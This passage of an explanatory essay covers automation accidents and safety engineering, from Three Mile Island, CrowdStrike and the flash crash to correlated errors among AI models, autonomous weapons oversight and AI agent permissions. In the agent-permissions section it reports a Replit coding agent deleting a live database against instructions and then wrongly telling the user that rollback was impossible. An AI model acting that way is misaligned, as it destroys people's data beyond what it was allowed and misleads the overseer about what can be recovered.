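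Scharre's retelling, which follows Perrow's book, contains more coincidences. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and stopped the pumps. Somebody had left a valve in the emergency water supply closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it was closed. The relief valve's indicator light then failed. In his view, the operators could not have known better.

The official accounts differ on several points. In its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attributes the loss of the pumps to either a mechanical or an electrical failure. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which investigated in 1979, found that the relief valve's light was working, but it showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, not that the valve had closed. A second light of the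 same kind would have been just as misleading, because the mistake was in the design.

The commission also blamed poor training and found that the operators had missed other signs of the open valve. If they had not cut back the emergency water, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open. The commission found that the plant's managers did not require "attention to detail as a way of life", and one shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms had always been lit in the control room. This evidence is at odds with Scharre's claim that disasters of this kind were not caused by sloppy organisations.

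The combination of failures was foreseeable, because it had already happened. In September 1977 a relief valve of the same kind stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators also interfered with the emergency water. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and a backup valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had made both reactors, warned in a memorandum that the same event at full power would quite possibly uncover the core. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised related warnings. Nobody passed these warnings on to the companies that ran the plants.

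The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that failures of management explain Three Mile Island better than Perrow's theory does. Three people had separately identified the same danger beforehand. This weakens a possible defense of Perrow, that large industries produce thousands of warnings and the important ones stand out only after an accident. The accident also lasted for hours, so it supports Perrow's claim that complexity confuses operators better than it supports his claim that tight coupling leaves them no time.

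### When every part works

Perrow describes accidents in which several parts fail and their failures interact. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that accidents also happen when every part meets its specification.

One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared during its descent in December 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a false signal from its legs. Engineers knew that the leg sensors could briefly indicate contact with the ground when the legs unfolded. The software was not supposed to act on the sensors until the lander had descended to 40 metres, but it had stored the earlier signal and so would have shut down the engines at that height. The sensors had behaved normally, and the written requirements for the software did not include discarding the false signal.

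Leveson concludes that reliability and safety are different properties. A part is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires, but safety depends on how the whole system behaves in its surroundings. The lander could be unsafe even if all its parts were reliable. A delivery drone that fails to take off is unreliable but injures nobody. More reliable parts would not stop a drone from hovering over a crowded market when its landing and climbing routines conflict.

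She also thinks Perrow gave up on engineering too early. He was right that duplicate parts add complexity, but engineers can make a system safer in other ways, for example by removing the hazard or simplifying the design.

Her own method, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, which may be people or programs, with the commands each one gives and the information it receives. For every command they ask in which circumstances it would be dangerous. The questions for a drone's command to stop its rotors might produce this table:

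| Way the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The drone has landed, but its rotors keep spinning as a customer reaches for the parcel |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The rotors stop in mid-air |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The rotors stop just before touchdown |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The rotors start again while the customer is unloading |

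Each answer becomes a constraint, such as "the rotors must not stop unless the drone is on the ground". The analysts then look for ways the system could violate the constraint, including cases where the controller is wrong about the state of the system. For the Mars lander, they would ask how the software could register a landing that had not happened. For Three Mile Island, they would ask how operators could tell that cutting the water supply was safe. The operators couldn't, because nothing measured the water level around the core. Analysts could have found both problems without assuming that any part was broken.

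The method depends on analysts thinking of the right circumstances, which is much easier after an accident. It also gives no probabilities, so analysts cannot use it to show whether an aircraft meets a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

### Copies that share a flaw

A shared flaw can disable a whole fleet of identical machines at once, which would not happen to a group of different machines. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 drones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about one fails each day, and the chance of ten or more failing on the same day is about one in 10 million. If instead a shared flaw disables all of them on one day in 1,000, the average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 fail on the same day. The beta-factor model describes the same problem among duplicate parts in one machine.

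Scharre worries most about this kind of failure in autonomous weapons. A soldier who misidentifies a target makes one mistake, but a software flaw could make every weapon of the same type attack the wrong targets at the same time. Differences between people offer some protection against such mass failures, though people with the same training and information also make the same mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Leveson tested the extent of this human variety with 27 versions of the same program. Students at two American universities wrote the versions without discussing them with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. In the main test, Knight and Leveson ran the versions on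 a million inputs and compared their answers with those of a separate program that had already passed several million tests.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently, and on some inputs eight failed at once.

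Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average of about 700 failures per million inputs for single versions and 40 for groups of three. If the versions had failed independently, the average for groups of three would have been about 1.5.

Knight and Leveson were replying mainly to Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of the technique, who had argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. They answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available, and that the critics had not tested for independence. A NASA study of 20 versions did test for it and also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the assumption of independence was false for their problem, not that voting was useless.

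Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). The agents made 69 attempts in three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of these, 27 never failed on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

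Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. These agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may cover them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through all three is much larger than the smallest circle that covers them.

Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. It mainly protected against one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173. When two or three members of a group made the circle mistake, the group could still fail on 419 inputs, about as many as a typical faulty program did alone.

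### How often AI models make the same mistake

Asking 12 AI models for a program costs far less than hiring 12 teams, so AI-written programs would be an inexpensive safeguard if they failed independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether they do, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

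Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers to factual questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

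Random choice is a low standard, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met might agree more than a third of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes using the other models in the sample to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide, then measuring whether a particular pair agrees more often than that. This can separate similarity specific to that pair from the difficulty of the question, but it cannot reveal a bias that all the models share.

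Shared errors weaken a majority vote, whatever causes them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but the vote did not show which one. Fifteen models with independent errors, each right 75 per cent of the time, would produce a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time.

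Models that share errors are also less reliable at checking one another. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. The result fits Ghanem's warning about AI models that check one another's code.

When many organisations use similar models, the models may all make errors that harm the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the quarter of applicants that a model ranked highest. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the figure includes correct rejections as well as shared errors.

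### The CrowdStrike update

The clearest recent case of many copies of a program failing together involved Falcon, which the American security company CrowdStrike sells to detect attacks on its customers' computers. Part of Falcon runs in the operating system's kernel, where it can observe almost everything but where a crash stops the whole machine. Because attackers keep changing their methods, CrowdStrike often sends out new detection rules without changing the program itself. The failure began with a mismatch between two parts of this system, one set up for 20 inputs and the other for 21.

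CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these rules caused a worldwide failure. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of rule whose definition file listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for months because the tests and the first rules used a "wildcard" for the last input. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never read the missing value.

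On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a rule that checked for a particular value in a twenty-first input. The program's list had only 20 inputs, so it tried to read past the end, reached memory it could not use, and crashed Windows. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, more than 8 million Windows systems repeatedly crashed and restarted. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

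CrowdStrike's tool for checking new rules before release was designed on the assumption that the program would supply 21 inputs, as the definition file stated. The rule relied on the same mistaken assumption, so the tool could not have caught the error and approved the rule. The program also lacked a bounds check, a common precaution that would have stopped it from reading a twenty-first item in a list of 20.

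CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed before they could download the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Ten days after the release, about 99 per cent of installations of the affected program were back online. The company had sent the rule to all its customers at once and has since adopted staged updates.

The accident met several of Perrow's conditions, since small faults combined and the update spread too fast for anyone to stop it. But it was easier to prevent than his theory suggests, because a single test with a real value for the last input would have exposed the mismatch.

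Microsoft estimated that the crash affected less than 1 per cent of Windows machines. It caused so much disruption because many airlines, hospitals and banks had bought the same security software. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* states that computers running Linux and macOS did not use the faulty file, so organisations that used a mixture of systems kept some of them working. A mixture is more work, though, because staff have to maintain and secure each system.

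### Programs with different owners

Programs that share no code can still fail together if they react to one another. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were each asking more than $1 million for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's program set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. Either rule would have worked against a competitor with a fixed price, but together they raised both prices by about 27% each round. The higher price reached $23.7 million before a person intervened.

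The stock market had a more serious failure on 6 May 2010, when American share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The event is now called the flash crash. The two federal agencies that regulate these markets published their explanation that September, beginning with a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price.

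High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few outside buyers had appeared. The fall stopped after an automatic circuit breaker paused futures trading for five seconds.

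The disturbance had already spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs had stopped trading when prices looked abnormal, which was a sensible precaution for each firm but left almost no buyers. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

Others have disputed the agencies' account. The exchange that ran the futures market pointed out that the fund's sales were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume, and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the fund was selling. The fund also sold about half its contracts after prices had begun to recover. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found in 2017 that the high-frequency traders had not changed their usual trading pattern as prices fell.

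In 2015 American prosecutors blamed part of the crash on Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. He had tried to mislead other traders' programs by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing such orders, but economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

None of these explanations requires a broken computer or a coding mistake. Each firm could test its own program on past prices, but past prices do not react to a new program's trades. Firms also keep their strategies secret, so nobody could have tested all the programs together before they traded in the same market. By contrast, the Waymo cars that blocked one another in San Francisco had a single owner that could change them all.

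### Robust yet fragile

In papers from 1999 onwards, the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle, after whom Doyle's catch is named, offered a more general explanation for such failures. They argued that protecting a system efficiently against expected disturbances can leave it very sensitive to others. They called such systems "robust, yet fragile".

Their best-known model is a forest where sparks fall more often in some places than others. A forester wants to grow as many trees as possible and can leave gaps to stop fires from spreading. The best design has many gaps where sparks are common and few where they are rare. Ordinary fires then destroy few trees, but a spark in an area with few gaps can burn a huge stand.

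A simpler example shows the trade-off. Suppose a forester can build 11 kilometres of firebreak, divided between two halves of a forest. Each fire burns 10/*r* hectares, where *r* is the length of firebreak, in kilometres, in the half where it starts. With 100 fires a year in the west and one in the east, the best plan puts 10 kilometres in the west and one in the east, because the best length in this model is proportional to the square root of the number of fires. The table compares this plan with an even split, before and after a new road changes where fires start.

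| Fires a year | 10 km west, 1 km east | 5.5 km in each half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 west, 1 east | 110 hectares burned | 184 hectares burned |
| 50 west, 50 east | 550 hectares burned | 182 hectares burned |

The tuned plan cuts losses by 40 per cent when the forecast is right but triples them when it is wrong. It may still be the better choice if the pattern of fires rarely changes.

Carlson and Doyle also argued that most of the complexity in an airliner or a living cell protects it from disturbances and is not needed for its basic function. If so, complexity accompanies rare, severe failures partly because designers added it to prevent common, mild ones. Falcon fits this description because its kernel access and rapid updates protected customers from new attacks but exposed them to a mistake by CrowdStrike.

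The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan is a larger example. As Scharre recounts, it withstood the shaking of the magnitude 9.0 earthquake in March 2011, and its backup generators started when the electricity grid failed. But the earthquake also caused a tsunami more than 40 feet high, which flooded 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators. Without power, the pumps could not cool the reactors. The designers had prepared for an earthquake, a power cut and a smaller flood, but not for an earthquake that also cut the power and caused a larger flood.

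In hindsight, almost any disaster looks like an unexpected disturbance, so the theory is useful only if engineers can identify in advance what a design neglects. They had done so at Fukushima, where a 2008 study for the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. The company had not raised the plant's defences by 2011.

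## Limiting the damage when a failure gets through

At Fukushima, a higher sea wall would have made a flood less likely, and more generators on high ground would have reduced the harm once the plant flooded. The one generator that survived kept two of the plant's six reactors cool.

Scharre defines "damage potential" as the harm a failing system can do before a person can correct it. For a weapon, it depends on the hazard of the task, the speed at which the weapon acts, the time until someone intervenes, the weapon's reach and the ammunition it carries. Identical weapons share software flaws, so he also wants armed forces to add up the damage potential of all units in use at the same time.

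He gives no formula, but most of these factors fit a simple sum. Suppose each failing unit takes *r* wrong actions a minute, someone intervenes after *t* minutes, each unit can take at most *m* actions, and *n* units share the flaw. The number of wrong actions is then

*n* × (the smaller of *r* × *t* and *m*)

Multiplying this by the average harm per action gives the damage. A longer reach raises *r*, because the unit finds more things to hit.

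In a hypothetical example, 20 autonomous drones, each carrying four missiles, hunt enemy radars. A flaw makes each drone fire at a friendly radar once every ten minutes.

| Minutes until someone intervenes | Wrong shots per drone | Wrong shots in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 |
| 40 | 4 | 80 |
| 180 | 4 (no missiles left) | 80 |

Cutting the response time from three hours to one would not reduce the damage, because the drones run out of missiles after 40 minutes. Loading two missiles instead of four would halve the worst case. So would running different software on half the drones, if the two programs had no flaw in common. In the CrowdStrike failure, each computer could crash only itself, so the damage came almost entirely from the number of computers that failed, *n*.

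### HARM and Harpy

Scharre compares two existing weapons that home in on radar signals and could use similar targeting software. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and searches a small area, so its operator has to aim it at a known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy can circle over a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dive into a radar its operator didn't know was there. Each weapon destroys itself on impact, so neither can hit more than one wrong target.

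However, the Harpy is much more likely than the HARM to find a wrong target. Suppose both weapons mistake certain civilian radars for military ones and encounter such a radar once every five hours of searching, on average. The chance of an encounter is 1 − e^(−4.5/300), or about 1.5 per cent, for the HARM over 4.5 minutes, and 1 − e^(−150/300), or about 39 per cent, for the Harpy over 150 minutes. The real gap would be wider, because the HARM also searches a smaller area.

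Someone who launches a HARM can consider whether the target radar is near houses, while someone who launches a Harpy can only judge the area in general. If a HARM goes astray, the operator can stop firing, but Harpies already in the air may be impossible to recall. If 20 were searching with this flaw, about eight would hit civilian radars.

On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American F-16 pilot fired a HARM, a missile that homes in on radar signals, at a radar that had locked onto his aircraft. The radar belonged to an American Patriot battery. The missile damaged the radar but injured nobody.

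Unlike a Harpy or a HARM, a reusable drone could fire several missiles and return. If a person had to approve each target, Scharre argues, the drone could search as widely as a Harpy and still have a damage potential close to a HARM's. Without that requirement, it could attack wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Commanders might also send such a drone on patrol during a crisis, which they would not do with a Harpy, and an attack that no person had approved could then start the fighting.

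### Approving, supervising and being absent

Scharre distinguishes three kinds of human control. A semi-autonomous machine stops after each task and waits for a person's approval ("human in the loop"). A supervised machine carries on unless a person stops it ("human on the loop"). With a fully autonomous machine, nobody can see what it is doing and correct it in time ("human out of the loop"). A device can move between categories. A thermostat is fully autonomous while its owner is out, but supervised when she checks it on her phone and can change the setting.

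People routinely confuse these terms, which matter for safety, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A weapon with a supervisor can do harm until the supervisor reacts, even though it may sound as safe as one that waits for approval.

A supervisor can prevent harm only if they can notice a failure, understand it and act in time. A car at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 150 metres in the five seconds a distracted driver might need to look up and take over. Scharre calls a steering wheel in that situation "merely the illusion of control", though an attentive driver in a slow car may find it useful.

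Human approval can also be a formality. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person that a system called Lavender had marked as a target, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined targets independently. If the officers' account is accurate, the people approving targets had almost no chance of catching a mistake.

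The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervisors often fail. Designers who distrust operators automate whatever they can and leave them the tasks that were too hard to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. But people lose skills they seldom use, and Bainbridge cited research in which even motivated people could watch effectively for rare events for only about half an hour. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

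### Air France 447

The crash of Air France Flight 447 fits her argument closely. French investigators reported in 2012 that the speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Losing the readings had also switched off the protection that normally stops pilots from stalling the aircraft.

The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without either co-pilot mentioning it. The warning then stopped because the computers rejected the very low speed readings as invalid. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

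Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. When they took over, the aircraft was flying normally, the controls worked, and they had several minutes to act. Having plenty of time to intervene therefore does not help much if the person does not understand what is happening.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, long after the clock error of 1991 had been fixed. On 23 March a Patriot killed the two crew of a British Tornado, and on 2 April another killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

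According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 report, the Patriot system classified the Tornado as a missile attacking the battery's radar because its criteria for such missiles were too broad. The battery received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. Its own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had a poor picture of who else was flying. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and had trained to recognise threats rather than false alarms. The crew decided to fire, but had little basis for rejecting the system's classification.

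In the second case, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes an officer ordering the launchers to be made ready without intending to fire. The system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriots defended, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the system had mistaken one flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would have reported about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and another two engagements were against friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent of the total.

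John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argued that the Army had treated automation as a substitute for skilled crews. A general described the job to him as nearly 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Crews practised routine drills, which taught them to operate the console but not to recognise when it was wrong. Hawley recommended reconsidering which tasks to automate and training crews to a much higher level of expertise.

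### What a person still adds

A person who cannot prevent the first failure may still prevent the next one. In the invented example, if a controller has to approve every shot, the 20 drones might destroy one friendly radar before the controllers learn of the mistake and stop. At worst, all 20 controllers would approve a wrong shot at the same moment and then stop. That would be 20 wrong shots, a quarter of the 80 that unsupervised drones could fire.

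People can also use information from outside the system. An officer who hears that a friendly aircraft is overdue can suspect the battery's software without knowing what is wrong with it, and can warn every other battery. But a warning only helps if it changes what the other crews do, and the second Patriot shootdown came ten days after the first.

Requiring approval slows a defence, and a slow defence can also lead to deaths. A Scud travelling at 1,680 metres a second covers 100 kilometres in about a minute, and a crew facing dozens at once could not consider each one carefully. In such cases, the limits on damage have to be partly automatic.

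### A simple controller in reserve

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described an automatic way to limit damage, called Simplex. A complex controller normally runs the machine, with a simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly as a backup. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the machine is about to enter a state from which that controller could no longer bring it to safety. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has advanced flight-control software and a backup based on the older and simpler rules of the 747.

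Suppose a delivery drone must never cross an airport's boundary. It flies at 15 metres a second, the simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and switching takes 0.2 seconds. The drone then needs

15 × 0.2 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 25.5 metres

to stop, so the monitor must switch before the drone is that close to the boundary. It does not have to know why the complex controller is flying the wrong way, and the complex controller may contain any number of bugs.

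The design fails if the engineers' assumptions about the drone are wrong. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs about 31 metres to stop and overshoots the boundary by almost 6 metres, even though the code is correct. A larger margin would prevent this but interrupt more normal flights. The monitor also needs trustworthy measurements. An attacker who spoofs the drone's satellite positioning can give the monitor and both controllers a false position at the same time.

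On Air France 447 the pilots were the backup for the autopilot. The autopilot disconnected while the aircraft was still easy to save, but nobody had verified that the pilots could take over safely. On American F-16s, automation also backs up the pilot. Since 2014 they have carried a system that pulls the aircraft up when it predicts a collision with the ground, and the US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

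### Trading halts

A short halt can break a chain of automatic reactions. During the flash crash, the five-second pause ended the fall in futures prices. A change in price triggers most halts. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent they close for the day. The 7 per cent limit stopped trading four times in March 2020.

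A halt can also speed up the fall it is meant to stop, because traders who expect one may rush to sell first. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt at 5 per cent and a closure for the day at 7 per cent. On 7 January prices reached both limits within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. The limits were so close together that traders had a strong reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended.

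Halting is suitable only for systems that can stop safely. Trading in shares can pause for 15 minutes, but an airliner cannot stop in the air, and the Waymo cars that waited at San Francisco junctions where the traffic lights were out blocked the streets.

### Staged updates and rollback

When a company first updates 1,000 of its 100,000 machines, it puts only 1 per cent of them at risk. If those machines crash more often than the rest, the company stops the update and rolls it back, restoring the old version.

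A rare fault may not show up in a small first group of machines. If a bug crashes one machine in 5,000 each day, a first group of 1,000 has only an 18 per cent chance of any crash on the first day, but a fleet of 100,000 would have about 20 crashes a day. A short trial can also miss faults that take time to develop. Patriot's clock error took about 20 hours to become dangerous, so a one-hour trial would not have revealed it. Releasing an update in stages also leaves most machines without a security fix for longer, so companies have to weigh the risk of a bad update against the risk of an attack.

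Rolling back can do harm if engineers have misidentified the cause. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital was running new code on only seven of its eight servers, because a technician had missed one. On the eighth, incoming orders activated an old, defective function that sent out a stream of unwanted trades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2013 that Knight's staff responded by removing the new code from the other seven servers. These still contained the old function, which then started running there too. Knight lost more than $460 million on about 45 minutes of trading.

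### Permissions for AI agents

An AI agent can act on many files or accounts before anyone reads its first message. Its owner can reduce *m* in the sum by limiting what it may access, how much it may spend or how many records it may change. Ordinary software outside the model enforces these limits by refusing any action that would exceed them or requesting approval for it.

An instruction to the model is a much weaker limit. In July 2025 a coding agent from the American company Replit deleted an entrepreneur's live database, although he had told it to make no more changes. The agent had permission to alter the database, so nothing outside the model stopped it. It also told him, wrongly, that a rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data. Replit then announced that it would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

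Permissions fail to prevent damage when they are broader than the task needs, or when they allow actions that are harmless separately but harmful together. An agent that may read private files and send email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. Frequent requests for approval recreate Bainbridge's problem, because people stop reading them. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that confining its coding agent to chosen folders and network connections had cut such requests by 84 per cent in internal use. People are more likely to pay attention to the remaining requests, but the protection also depends on the boundary being sound.

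### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on such limits for weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It is meant to prevent "unintended engagements". The 2012 version defined these as uses of force that damage people or objects the operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists).

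The directive requires testers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use practical countermeasures. This is hard to do fully because enemies hide their countermeasures until a war. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. These limits reduce *t* and the weapon's reach. Operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls, and a change in how it operates, such as one made by machine learning, requires new tests.

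The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports, but it does not ban fully autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The US Department of Defense also exempts from this review some supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden, large-scale attacks. That exemption covers missile defences like Patriot, the kind of weapon that caused the shootdowns of 2003. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 without adding major new restrictions, according to Breaking Defense.

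Congress made one change in its defence act for fiscal 2026, requiring the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The requirements described above are from the 2023 version.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the update should also cover software that assigns targets to many weapons at once. The directive already defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, but officials tend to apply this definition only to drones and missiles. The calculation of damage potential supports the proposal, because a flaw in that software could misdirect every weapon it commands. CSIS also wants the US military to experiment with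 autonomy sooner, because Russia is already learning from autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

Military practice may be moving from approving AI actions towards supervising them. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting guidance the Pentagon revised in April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. But such a system could begin a wrong action before anyone had considered it, and the damage would depend on how quickly the person monitoring it noticed.

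Without monitoring, *t* lasts until somebody happens to notice the damage. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten did not know whether their systems would have continuous monitoring after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten officials are too few to represent the whole department.

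## Whether more automation has meant more accidents

Commercial aviation is the longest test of the three concerns, because airliners have become more automated with each generation and investigators have studied nearly every fatal jet crash. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides Western-built jets into four generations. Its accident rates are ten-year averages per million flights, and a hull loss means an aircraft damaged beyond economic repair.

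| Generation | Cockpit | Ten years to | Fatal accidents | Hull losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | about 1981 | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2, from 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttles | about 2008 | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 2025 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire | 2025 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

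In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers move the control surfaces in response to the pilots' inputs. They normally block inputs that would stall the aircraft or take it outside other safe limits. These jets run far more software than the first-generation jets of the 1950s, yet their fatal accident rate is about a sixtieth as high.

Much of that fall has other causes. Engines became more reliable, air traffic control improved, and from the 1970s airlines began training crews to question one another's decisions. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. The first generation's figure is also for flying around 1980, so comparing it with 2025 attributes every improvement in between to changes in the cockpit.

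Generations 3 and 4 flew during the same ten years, which removes most of that problem. But older jets more often carry cargo or fly for poorer airlines. Airbus also has an interest in the result, because its aircraft made 79 per cent of generation 4's flights in 2025.

The difference between types of accident is better evidence that the automation itself helped. Limits on dangerous manoeuvres should mainly prevent loss of control in flight. Over their whole service lives, generation 4 aircraft have a rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents 91 per cent lower than generation 3's, but their rate of running off the runway is only 60 per cent lower. A better-run airline would presumably have fewer accidents of every type. Airbus' *Accident Rates* also reports that generation 4 had no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the decade to 2025.

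### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, is the main counter-example. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to raise the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

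On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times and the pilots kept pulling it back up, until they lost control and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

On an earlier 737, the same sensor fault would have set off false warnings without pushing the nose down. The extra automation therefore made a survivable fault fatal, although the software did what Boeing had specified.

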